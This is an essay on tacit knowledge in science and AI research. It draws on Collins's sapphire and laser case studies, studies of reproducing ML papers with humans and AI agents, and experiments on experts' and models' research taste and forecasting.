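For about twenty years, physicists at Moscow State University had claimed that they could get sapphire crystals to vibrate for far longer than anyone else could. The quality factor, Q, measures this, and is higher the more slowly a vibration dies away. The Russians reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸, while no group elsewhere had got above about 5 × 10⁷. By the standard formula, a crystal vibrating 40,000 times a second, as these small samples roughly did, would lose about 63% of its energy in 27 minutes at the Russian value and in a little over 3 minutes at the highest value elsewhere. The difference mattered because physicists were choosing a material for the mirrors of new gravitational-wave detectors, and those mirrors need a very high Q.

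*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) follows a group at Glasgow University that tried to reproduce the measurement. In the summer of 1998 the group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Chekhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and over three weeks the group tried twenty ways of suspending it but never got a Q above about 2 × 10⁷. When they emailed him, he checked his notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

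Chekhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece of sapphire, and after a week's work they measured a Q of over 10⁸. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, so the Russians' success had not depended on special crystals. By September a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russians present.

But working alongside the Russians may not have been essential. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the result independently.

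Much of what the Glasgow group learned sounds trivial. The experimenter hangs the crystal from a thread, sets it vibrating in a vacuum and tries to keep it from losing energy. Chekhov used a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group, because a short one is less likely to pick up the crystal's vibration. He also accepted a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time and let him do more of them. He used fine silk instead of their piano wire, and greased it with lard or with skin grease, by running it across his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists tried this too and found that some people's skin grease worked better than others', so they recorded in their notebooks whose they had used.

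The Russians had published some of this in a 1985 book in English. They wrote that a fatty film, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. The book also had a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily have taken this for a simplified drawing. Like Ryle's bad chess player with his maxims, the reader could have the information without knowing how to use it.

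Collins's paper lists most of these tricks in ordinary English, so a lot of the skill was relational, the kind that people could describe if they made the effort. He had more trouble putting quantities into words. One experimenter could look at the band of grease on a crystal and say there was probably not quite enough, but there were no words for the right amount. There were also no words for how much care to take. Before Chekhov's visits, the Glasgow physicists would have accepted a value after getting it several times in a morning, whereas Chekhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days.

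As a partial remedy, Collins proposes that authors state how hard their result was to get. In his invented example, a team reports that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about 7 runs. A reader who had failed 30 times would then know it was too early to give up, though the report would not teach anyone how to grease a thread.

The Glasgow group kept going because they trusted Chekhov. Their leader told Collins that after working with someone for a week, "you either trust them or you don't". Kahneman was just as sure about his officer candidates, and he was wrong, but the Glasgow group's trust was easier to test. A crystal can lose energy in many unnoticed ways, but hardly anything can accidentally keep it vibrating, so mistakes nearly always make the measured Q too low. A high reading was therefore good evidence that Chekhov had been right.

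Scientists do not always have such a check. *Annotated bibliography* (2023), a guide to the philosophy of astrophysics, summarises what Collins calls the "experimenter's regress". In frontier science, researchers may find that the best way to test a result is to check that the apparatus works, but that the best way to test the apparatus is to see whether it gives the right result. Collins's main example is Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed to have detected gravitational waves decades before the accepted detection.

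### Learning physics by talking

Collins thinks an outsider can learn to judge this work without doing it, even if people pass on the skills through contact. He calls this *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk and judge like a specialist, gained through long conversation with specialists. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) accept that nobody can learn a practice from conversation, and claim only that someone can come to understand it well enough to make technical judgements as good as a practitioner's.

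Collins himself is the best-known example. He began interviewing gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, and from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including sociologists. He went to nearly all their conferences and talked physics with them over meals, but he could not do their calculations or help build their equipment.

A gravitational-wave physicist tested what Collins, a sociologist, had learned by setting seven technical questions, which Collins and another physicist in the field answered in writing. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers and tried to say which were the sociologist's. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reported that seven could not tell and two picked Collins as the physicist. The test was generous to him in some ways. Collins and Evans say that the questions excluded mathematics and personal matters,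 and that somebody edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports the results of a harder test that Collins took in 2015, after his contact with the field had declined. The test had eight new questions, and markers gave each answer 1 to 4 points without knowing who had written it, for a maximum of 32. This time he included physicists from neighbouring fields and social scientists who knew his work.

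| Who answered | Average mark from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from two social scientists unfamiliar with the field |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three physicists from neighbouring fields | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the other physicists. Those physicists worked in the same department as the specialists, and the best of them had learned what he knew from seminars, review committees and popular articles. He had some contact with the specialists, but far less than Collins, who had years of it.

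In the right-hand column, the unfamiliar social scientists gave everybody about the same mark. Like Goldman's novice, they got little help from the answers alone. That should worry anyone who hopes to recognise an expert by reading what they write.

Collins stresses that he learned by talking, not by reading. *A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2016) uses a separate term, "primary source knowledge", for what an outsider can get from technical journals without belonging to the field. Such knowledge can mislead, as it could with a 1996 paper in which Weber claimed to have found a link between his supposed gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked physicists about the paper, he found that only he had read it. Weber's reputation had sunk so low that they ignored it. Yet to an outsider the paper looked as if it might merit a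 Nobel prize, and nearly twenty years later it still passed the automated screening of a large online archive of physics papers.

Interactional expertise also fades. In the 2015 test, Collins marked down the physicists' answers to a question about building detectors underground, because he thought the main benefit was avoiding disturbances from moving air. Physicists had accepted this view ten years earlier, but had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem. He could fill such gaps with a short conversation, but he found it harder to keep track of which people to take seriously. When physicists began emailing one another about the first detection in September 2015, he knew roughly 20 of the 45 people writing, and he guesses that he would have known 40 a few years earlier.

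If the same holds for AI, someone who has never trained a model could still understand the field about as well as those who have, but probably not from papers alone.

The evidence is thin, however, because it rests largely on one man testing his own theory. Collins and Evans call the strongest version of their claim a bold conjecture. Their critic Ribeiro found that people more immersed in practical work tend to understand it better, though Collins and Evans reply that such people also hear more talk about it.

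A more serious problem with applying the tests to forecasts is that the markers were checking whether an answer sounded right to specialists. If all the specialists had shared a mistake, Collins would have scored well by sharing it too, as he presumably would have in 2005 with his answer about moving air. Someone who spends years talking to AI researchers may learn to predict what they will say about the future without learning anything about the future itself.

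### Novices with a language model

Readers can ask a language model follow-up questions, unlike a paper, so it might supply some of what readers of the laser papers were missing. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on biology tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions, with nobody to teach them the techniques. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a language model.

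Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group, who had no language models (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the language-model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to about 2.6 times that rate. The language-model group tended to get further through the intermediate steps. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably more capable.

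The trial compares two ways of learning without an experienced person in the room, so we cannot tell from the low success rates whether an apprenticeship would have worked better. Most of the novices may just have needed more time. Both groups had text and video, and both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

Hong and colleagues also report forecasts from experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. They expected 27% of the language-model group and 12% of the internet group to succeed. Both forecasts were far too high. But the researchers had expected one of the tasks to be difficult without a mentor, and 55% of the internet group managed it. So specialists can either underestimate or overestimate how much of a skill is tacit.

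### From laboratory skill to forecasts

One objection to using these cases is that they involve manual skills that take practice, such as greasing a thread, whereas making a prediction about AI takes no dexterity. Collins himself says the laser was probably "untypically suitable" for his argument, since the field was new and much of the knowledge was built into visible equipment.

I think the objection is only partly right, because much of what the copiers lacked had little to do with their hands.

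A person needs to know that it matters to move a capacitor closer to an electrode or choose a shorter thread, but doing so takes no special dexterity. The physicists who ignored Weber's 1996 paper were not using a manual skill either. So when an AI researcher says that she knows which published results to take seriously, or how much trouble a tidy paper leaves out, an outsider has good reason to believe her and would struggle to learn the same things from the papers.

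A laboratory soon found out whether its laser worked, and the Glasgow physicists trusted Chekhov about sapphire after watching him work with it. Someone's skill at fixing training runs does not justify the same trust in their forecast of when human-level AI will arrive.

The laser's history also gives little reason to trust specialists' foresight. According to Collins, the inventors built the first one despite spoken and written assurances that the principle could not possibly work, and their success seems to have surprised most people. The improved version resulted from changes that worked for reasons its builders had not expected, and one of them later said he had four theories of how it worked, which contradicted each other. This is only one case, and people who say that a new device won't work are probably right more often than not. But even these builders, who could make a laser that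 nobody else could copy from written sources, had to try each change to find out what it would do.

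## Rebuilding AI systems from papers and training notes

Software should be easier to copy than a laser, because a machine-learning method is a set of calculations and its inventors could in principle write down every step. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tested this in practice. Between 2012 and 2017 he tried to implement the methods in 255 papers, the oldest from 1984, using only his own code and standard software libraries. He excluded any paper if he had looked at its authors' code before succeeding. He counted a paper as reproduced if his program confirmed at least three-quarters of its claims, with some leeway. If a paper claimed its method ran 700 times faster than its rivals, 300 times faster was close enough.

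By this standard Raff reproduced 162 of the papers, or 63.5%. The physicists who tried to build the TEA laser from written sources alone never managed it, so readers of machine-learning papers seem much better off. But some of the papers Raff tried to reproduce described famous algorithms that many people had already reproduced, and he could read lecture notes about those. He was also very persistent, and worked on one paper on and off for four and a half years.

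### Which papers a reader could use

Raff recorded 26 features of each paper and found that ten were associated with success. These are some of the largest contrasts:

| Feature of the paper | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Raff could implement it after one reading | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| He needed six or more readings | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| It specified its hyperparameters (settings that the researcher chooses, such as the size of the model) | 138 of 192 (72%) |
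| It did not specify them | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Mainly experimental | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| Mainly theoretical | 31 of 84 (37%) |
| It needed a cluster of computers | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| An author answered Raff's email | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| No author answered | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Papers with more tables were reproduced more often, perhaps because a table gives the reader an exact number to aim for. Papers with more equations per page were reproduced less often. The difference in how often Raff read the papers is partly circular, since he would naturally go back to a paper that was giving him trouble.

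The 4% is a poor guide to how often a reader can reproduce a paper without help. Raff emailed authors about only 50 papers, often because something in the paper was unclear or missing. He reproduced 46% of those 50, compared with 68% of the other 205, so they were probably harder than average. The email figures are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that success depends on contact with someone who has done the work, as it did with the TEA laser.

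The authors who replied may also have differed from those who did not. Authors who remember the work well and care whether others can use it are more likely to answer an email, and they probably wrote clearer papers. Those who suspect that their method is fragile have less reason to answer. Raff adds that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying. To measure the effect of the replies, he would have had to collect them all and then open only a random half.

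Still, the gap between 85% and 4% is so large that some of it is probably real. Raff did not log why each attempt failed, but he remembers ambiguous notation, missing steps and "minor" details that made a big difference. An author could explain most of this in an email, so it is relational tacit knowledge. Raff rarely suspected that a paper's results were false.

The ten papers that needed a cluster are a small sample but the most relevant to today's AI, because companies train all the leading models on clusters. Raff had access to a cluster but failed to reproduce any of the ten. He wonders whether cluster software was immature or whether the papers left out too much about how the authors had organised their clusters.

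All of this comes from one man with his own strengths and gaps. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning and none of the six on Bayesian methods, and he warns readers not to conclude much from that.

### AI agents as readers

Researchers now run similar tests on AI agents, which are language models that can write and run code by themselves. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading 2024 conference from scratch, without looking at the authors' code. One author of each paper helped break it down into small requirements that an agent either meets or fails, 8,316 across the 20 papers. The researchers ran each agent's finished code on a clean machine, and another language model graded the results. The score is the share of requirements met, weighted by importance.

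Besides the text, the agents received clarifications in advance from the papers' authors. Raff also wrote to authors, but not all of them replied.

The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%, but its score rose to 24.4% when the researchers prevented it from finishing early and told it to work step by step. So some of the low scores were due to agents stopping early, regardless of what the papers contained.

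For comparison, Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a machine learning PhD or were studying for one. They had the same clarifications as the agents and could use AI assistants. Three people attempted each paper, and only the best attempt counted. On three of the papers, the humans averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1. The model was ahead at first, but it hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after about a day. The humans' scores were still rising slowly, so it is hard to say how much of their shortfall came from a lack of knowledge and how much from a lack of time.

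Later scores are much higher, but they probably come from an easier version of the test, in which the grader reads the code without running it. *DeepCode* (2025) reports 73.5% for its agent. On a smaller set of papers, it reports 75.9% for the agent and 72.4% for human experts. Experts scored 41.4% on the full test, so the 72.4% is unlikely to be on the same scale. Starace and colleagues found that o1's scores on the full test and the easier version were only weakly correlated.

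Code can look right without working, as Collins's circuit diagram did. In *Paper2Code* (2025), a language model rated sets of code on a five-point scale without the original authors' code for comparison. It gave machine-written code about 4.7 and the original authors' code about 4.8, though the machine-written code had less than a third as many functions.

A newer test, *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), does run the code. It used 100 papers from a 2025 conference and fixed in advance which result an agent had to reproduce and how much computing it could use. Four agents each tried every paper once. The best success rate was 41% where the authors had released their code, data and trained model, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it also had to write the code.

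Raff chose papers that interested him and could take years over them, whereas each agent had one attempt and a budget, so the gap between his 63.5% and this 15% doesn't show that papers have got worse or that machines are poor readers. But the 41% is informative, because those agents had nearly everything the authors could have given them and still failed most of the time.

The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 runs, was writing the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. An experienced researcher checks as she goes, probably without thinking of it as a skill, but the habit is easy to put into words. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) gives agents a written procedure that requires them to keep records and pass checks before they can mark a result as matched. It reports that agents following it replicated four papers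 over twelve runs. But three of those papers are well known and date from 2016 or 2017, so the models had probably seen other people's versions during training.

### Putting the craft on paper

A paper describes a method that worked and usually leaves out the attempts that failed. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) is an attempt by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, to write down what is missing. It says published reports apply "a bit of rosy retrospection" and omit the sudden jumps in error and the debugging at two in the morning. Tunstall, one of its authors, claims in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

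In 2022, Meta released a language model called OPT-175B together with a 114-page logbook by the engineers who kept the training going. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* says the company published its notes so that other researchers could build on the work more easily.

*OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on Meta's OPT model, calculates that training should have taken about 33 days on roughly 1,000 chips, given the speed they reached while working. The run actually took 63 days by the calendar, or 56 according to one of the engineers, so the chips were doing useful work only 52% to 59% of the time. Someone who has never trained a model could learn from this to allow nearly twice the theoretical time for a first large run, although the right multiple will differ with newer equipment.

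She would have more trouble with what Meta's engineers did during those weeks. They lowered the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, several times during the run. This tells a reader that the rate can be lowered, but the hard part is deciding when and by how much. The Glasgow physicists had the same trouble judging how much grease to put on a thread.

The main lesson of Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* is to test each change to a big model in small, cheap experiments before including it in the full training run. These experiments, called "ablations", change one part of a model and compare the results. Any newcomer can understand the rule, and following it would save her from some expensive mistakes.

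But she can't test every change, so she has to guess which ones are worth an experiment. Then she has to decide whether a small improvement is real or just noise, and whether it will hold up in a model a hundred times larger.

Some of this judgement can be written down too. An earlier Hugging Face manual drew on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how to train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*. Someone who can look up the results of thousands of runs needs less intuition to predict what will happen, at least until the hardware changes.

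Faults are harder to prepare for. Tunstall mentions a bug in how the team divided the model's calculations among chips, which spoiled a run for days unnoticed. Readers can now look for that bug, but the next one will be different, and noticing a problem when the computer reports no error takes a sense of what a normal run looks like.

We can therefore still only guess how far such manuals replace experience. A proper test would be to give a manual to some newcomers and not to others, then compare the models each group trained. Hong and colleagues did a similar test in biology, giving some newcomers language models instead of a manual.

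### Is there a "secret sauce"?

If a company has know-how that others lack, its models should perform better than other models trained with the same amount of computing. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted an equation of this form:

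log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, after a correction for guessing. It is 0 for a score of 50%, about −0.8 for 30% and about +1.7 for 85%. In the equation, ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. The period effect is the progress that all companies share, the company effect is the "secret sauce", and the remainder is what is specific to one model.

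Dividing a company's effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the result gives the equivalent multiple of compute. Microsoft's effect of 1.41 means its models did as well as those of a typical small developer with about 60 times as much compute. DeepSeek's effect of 0.28 is equivalent to only 2.3 times as much compute.

Compute explains 32% of the differences in score across all 809 models, and company effects explain 14%, or up to 34% in some narrower samples. At the frontier, meaning among the best models of the time, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. They also break down two changes over time, in log-odds:

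| Source of the change | Best model: from Llama 2 70B (30%) to GPT-4.5 (85%) | Smallest major-company model to score at least 15%: from Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total (rounded) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, which is more than enough to explain its whole improvement over that model. Nvidia's Minitron matched an older Google model with a fiftieth of the compute, and company-specific techniques contributed as much to this as shared progress did. On these figures, such techniques matter more for reducing the compute that small models need than for improving the best models.

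That conclusion is less certain than the headline suggests, because the evidence is weakest for the companies that matter most here. The best estimate for OpenAI makes it about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the standard error is almost as large as the effect. A rough 95% range runs from a fifth as efficient to about 550 times as efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise, so the study does not show whether the leading laboratories have a valuable secret.

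OpenAI has not said how much compute GPT-4.5 used. The study relies on an outside guess, which is about eight times Epoch AI's own speculative figure for Grok 4, a later model. If the guess is ten times too high, the contribution of compute falls from 2.9 to about 2.1, which would still be the largest in the column. Mertens and colleagues get similar results when they drop all models with such guesses, but this removes large closed models, which are the ones that might contain a secret.

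They also leave out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of companies' recent progress has come from these models, but the data end in March 2025, just as they were spreading.

A deeper problem is that it takes skill to use 5,000 times as much computing, as Raff's ten failures with clusters and Meta's idle chips suggest, yet the equation counts the whole gain as an effect of compute. So it would be wrong to infer that skill explains only the remaining 10–20% of frontier performance.

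The company effect includes things other than tacit knowledge, such as a good private dataset. It can also include the benefit of training a small model on a large one's answers. The small model then looks very efficient, because the calculation ignores the computing that went into the large one.

Among models from the same major developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Some of these models were probably specialised for other tasks, but a company with a reliable secret recipe should get more consistent results.

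### What a four-month lag shows

The progress of open models gives a rougher but more current test. In October 2025, Epoch AI used an index combining many tests of ability to estimate that the best open models were on average three months behind the best closed ones. Its May 2026 estimate was four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags in particular areas, including six to seven months in cybersecurity as of October 2026 and about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

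scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these estimates measure how long ago a closed model reached the level open models have now, which may differ from how long open models will take to reach today's best. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but by the end of April OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had scored 158.2.

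The lag may also be longer than it looks, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the gap is almost twice as large on the private tests. Doubling Epoch AI's figure would give a lag of about eight months.

Even eight months is short compared with the time it takes to become an expert. If the leaders depended on a craft that takes five years to learn, and rivals had to learn it from scratch, the rivals would be about five years behind. The rivals also have less compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In the equation from Mertens and colleagues, having a tenth of the training compute would lower a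 score of 80% to about 64%. So the rivals must have techniques of their own or be getting the leaders' techniques quickly.

Insiders could still know things that outsiders do not. The lag has not disappeared, which suggests that the leaders keep making discoveries, but each one seems to stop giving them an advantage within a year.

But a short lag does not show that anyone could have written the knowledge down, because a rival can also catch up in months by hiring the engineer who did the work. The TEA laser spread in much this way. Hiring from rivals limits how long a company can keep know-how to itself, even if much of that know-how is tacit.

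Developers can also use *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This copies some of the stronger model's ability without teaching the developer how that ability was produced. If followers rely heavily on distillation, the leaders know more than the lag between them suggests, and followers would fall further behind if they lost access to the stronger models.

People disagree about how much copying matters. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* argues that distillation closes the costly last part of the gap, though it also credits Chinese laboratories with excellent researchers and strong models of their own. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in the question. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* says copying from American models can have contributed only a little to Kimi K3, which came third on one widely used index.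 But a high ranking is not good evidence of where a model's abilities came from, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data.

The best case for rediscovery is probably DeepSeek's R1. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users, which made copying harder. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, followed four months later, whereas open models had needed more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 did not quite catch up with o1. DeepSeek's researchers also had the advantage of knowing that a model of this kind could work, which OpenAI's researchers had not known at the start.

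## Predicting which AI research ideas will work

OpenAI's researchers had to bet on reasoning models before anyone knew they would work. AI researchers call skill at such bets "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides taste into picking problems worth solving, designing experiments, and interpreting the results. Taste saves a lot of time because many promising ideas fail and testing them is slow. Researchers spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea in one set described in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025).

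Research taste is a good candidate for tacit knowledge. Wen and colleagues say that even experts acquire it only through substantial experience, and a researcher may struggle to explain why she prefers one idea to another. But others can test the ideas and score her choices as they would score forecasts, without knowing her reasons.

### Forty-five pairs of ideas

Wen and colleagues took pairs of ideas from published papers, such as two methods for getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. They asked 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, which idea in each pair had done better on most of the paper's tests. They assigned five researchers to each of five topics, and about two-thirds of the 25 had published on their topic. The researchers read descriptions of both ideas with the results removed and spent about nine minutes on each pair.

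The majority vote of the five experts was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up related papers. It was right on 29 of the 45, or 64.4%. Both figures are rough because there were so few pairs, with 95% intervals of about 34% to 63% for the experts and 50% to 78% for the system. The system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs, so these 45 were probably harder than average, and the experts might have done better on the rest.

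The experts hardly agreed with one another. Their individual answers matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's result counts toward that majority.

Wen and colleagues also give a figure of 60.0% for the best expert on each topic, which they treat as a ceiling on human performance. But they picked the best experts by their scores on the same questions. With about nine pairs per topic, the best of five people guessing at random would get nearly 70% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence that any of these experts could predict better than chance.

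Wen and colleagues' system scored 77% when they trained it only on which idea had won. It scored 48% when they trained it to write out its reasoning first, using examples of its own reasoning that had led to correct answers. What it learned did not take the form of arguments, and they describe it as a black box. The system acquired some of this skill from documents, without running experiments, even though nobody has put the skill into words. This is evidence against the idea that research taste comes only from doing research. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) likewise reports that small models trained to compare ideas do as well as leading models or better.

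The best test of such a system uses unpublished ideas, which it cannot have read about. Wen and colleagues tested theirs on 33 pairs of unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right (63.6%). This is encouraging, but someone guessing could do as well with a bit of luck.

### What a score near chance shows

These experts could not reliably tell which of two published ideas had done better after a few minutes with summaries of both. An expert's opinion on whether a short research proposal will work is therefore unlikely to be very reliable.

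The experts may still have good taste, because the test left out the worst ideas. Both ideas in each pair were good enough for someone to publish or use as a comparison. Similarly, a football scout may be good at spotting which teenagers will turn professional but unable to predict which of two professionals will score more goals this season.

The summaries also left out some information. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how much a proposed change would alter a program's score. The three strongest models predicted better when given the code as well as the description, though most of the differences were within the margin of error.

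*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) showed ten machine-learning researchers an artificial dataset and three complete recipes for training a small neural network on it, and asked which recipe would give the best result. The researchers were right 51.0% of the time on average, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so they did have some feel for the answer. The best of them scored 66.0%, but even if all ten were equally good, the top score would probably have been about 60% by chance. Leading language models scored around 76%. The networks were much smaller, and the training much shorter, than in real research.

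Some tasks may offer an expert nothing to go on. In A/B testing, a company shows two versions of a page to different customers and compares the results. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports that 15 people with at least two years' experience of A/B testing predicted 48.5% of the outcomes correctly, and 49.3% of those they felt most confident about. Such people get quick and clear feedback, which is one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, but they apparently had no valid cues to learn from.

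### Experts who can see results as they go

The experts in these tests had to choose without running any experiments. Researchers normally choose within their own projects, where they know the code, remember what has already failed, and can try an idea on a small scale before committing to it. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such trials help an AI research agent. The agent's average score was 0.684 on its own, 0.711 when a second model picked which of its ideas to run, and 0.729 when that second model could also run small pilot experiments.

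Jaffe and Sherburn tested people under more natural conditions. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, and gave them eight unpublished research tasks, such as choosing the data for training a language model. An expert described an experiment in words, an AI coder ran it and reported the results, and the expert designed the next one. This could continue for up to 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Language models did the same tasks with the same coder, so the comparison depended on the choice of experiments rather than programming skill.

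The multiplier compares how much computing a model and an expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Jaffe and Sherburn compared each model with the best expert attempt at each task. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, which means the experts could match its final score with about 7% of its computing.

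This is probably the best evidence that experts have taste. In the test by Wen and colleagues, o1 without special training did about as poorly as the experts. When both could run experiments and learn from the results, the best experts did far better. The comparison is loose because the experts and tasks were different, but it suggests that much of a researcher's skill is knowing what to do after the first result comes in.

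Models have since caught up on these tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The experts still did some things better. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. A supervisor could teach a student the experts' rule in a minute, though an observer might call it good taste.

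Two limitations count against concluding that machines now have better taste than people. First, the tasks came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from two earlier models on four of the tasks, the models' multipliers fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Second, they did not test whether models can choose good problems, and a researcher may wait years to learn whether she chose well.

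### An agent and a reader of its plans

If a researcher knows more about her experiments than she has written down, she should predict their results better than someone who has read only her plans. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested this on AI agents. It gave six models seven recent papers and had each model propose five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team. For each experiment, the agent registered a hypothesis, a method, and a numerical threshold for the result, then stated the probability that the result would pass the threshold. A separate agent ran the experiments.

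Kanke also asked a fresh copy of the same model for forecasts, showing it only the original paper and the five registrations. The proposing agent had also read the paper's code, searched the literature, and considered other ideas (in a team, several copies of the model shared this work). Both forecasters were the same model, so any advantage for the agent should come from something it had learned and not written down.

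Kanke found that agents had no clear advantage over a reader in predicting whether their experiments would succeed. The agents' Brier score was 0.192, and the difference between agent and reader was −0.006 (95% interval −0.021 to 0.009), slightly in the agent's favour. A forecaster who gave every experiment the average success rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240. So the agents did know something about their experiments, but a reader could get most or all of it from what was written.

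Which model read the registrations mattered more. With the same registrations, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.179 and a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, scored 0.216 (lower is better). Astra even predicted the results of Luna's experiments better than Luna did, scoring 0.184 against Luna's 0.251.

We cannot apply this result to people. An agent that has spent a session reading a paper has little experience that its copy lacks. Both copies share any feel for research the model picked up in training, so the test could not detect it. The human equivalent would be giving the plan to a colleague with the same twenty years in the field, and nobody claims that such a colleague would be unable to follow it. Kanke also points out that the registrations had to be complete enough for another agent to carry out. Human researchers seldom write down that much. The physicist who drew the laser circuit, for example, left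 out where to put the capacitor.

*SciΠvot* (2026) comes closer to testing this with people. Thirteen PhD students and postdocs read the records of projects they had not worked on, with an AI assistant to explain them, and chose between two plans, one of which reflected a senior researcher's correction. They picked the corrected plan in 182 of 248 cases (73.4%), where guessing would give 50%. People with less experience could therefore recover a good part of the senior researchers' judgement from the record, though the senior researchers were not necessarily right.

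### People against GPT-4o

People can also make better use of evidence than AI models. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked people and GPT-4o to forecast 100 advances in AI from the same packets of evidence.

| Question | People | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it happen by a given date? | 73.0% | 52.5% | 50% |
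| Which of four methods will achieve it? | 67.0% | 40.0% | 25% |
| In which month will it appear? (1 = exactly right) | 0.65 | 0.54 | – |

In the last row, the people's score is what a forecaster would get by being off by about four months every time, and GPT-4o's is what one would get by being off by about six.

The comparison favours the people in one respect. GPT-4o's knowledge stops in October 2023, but the people answered after many of the advances had happened. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but they still knew how quickly AI had moved since then.

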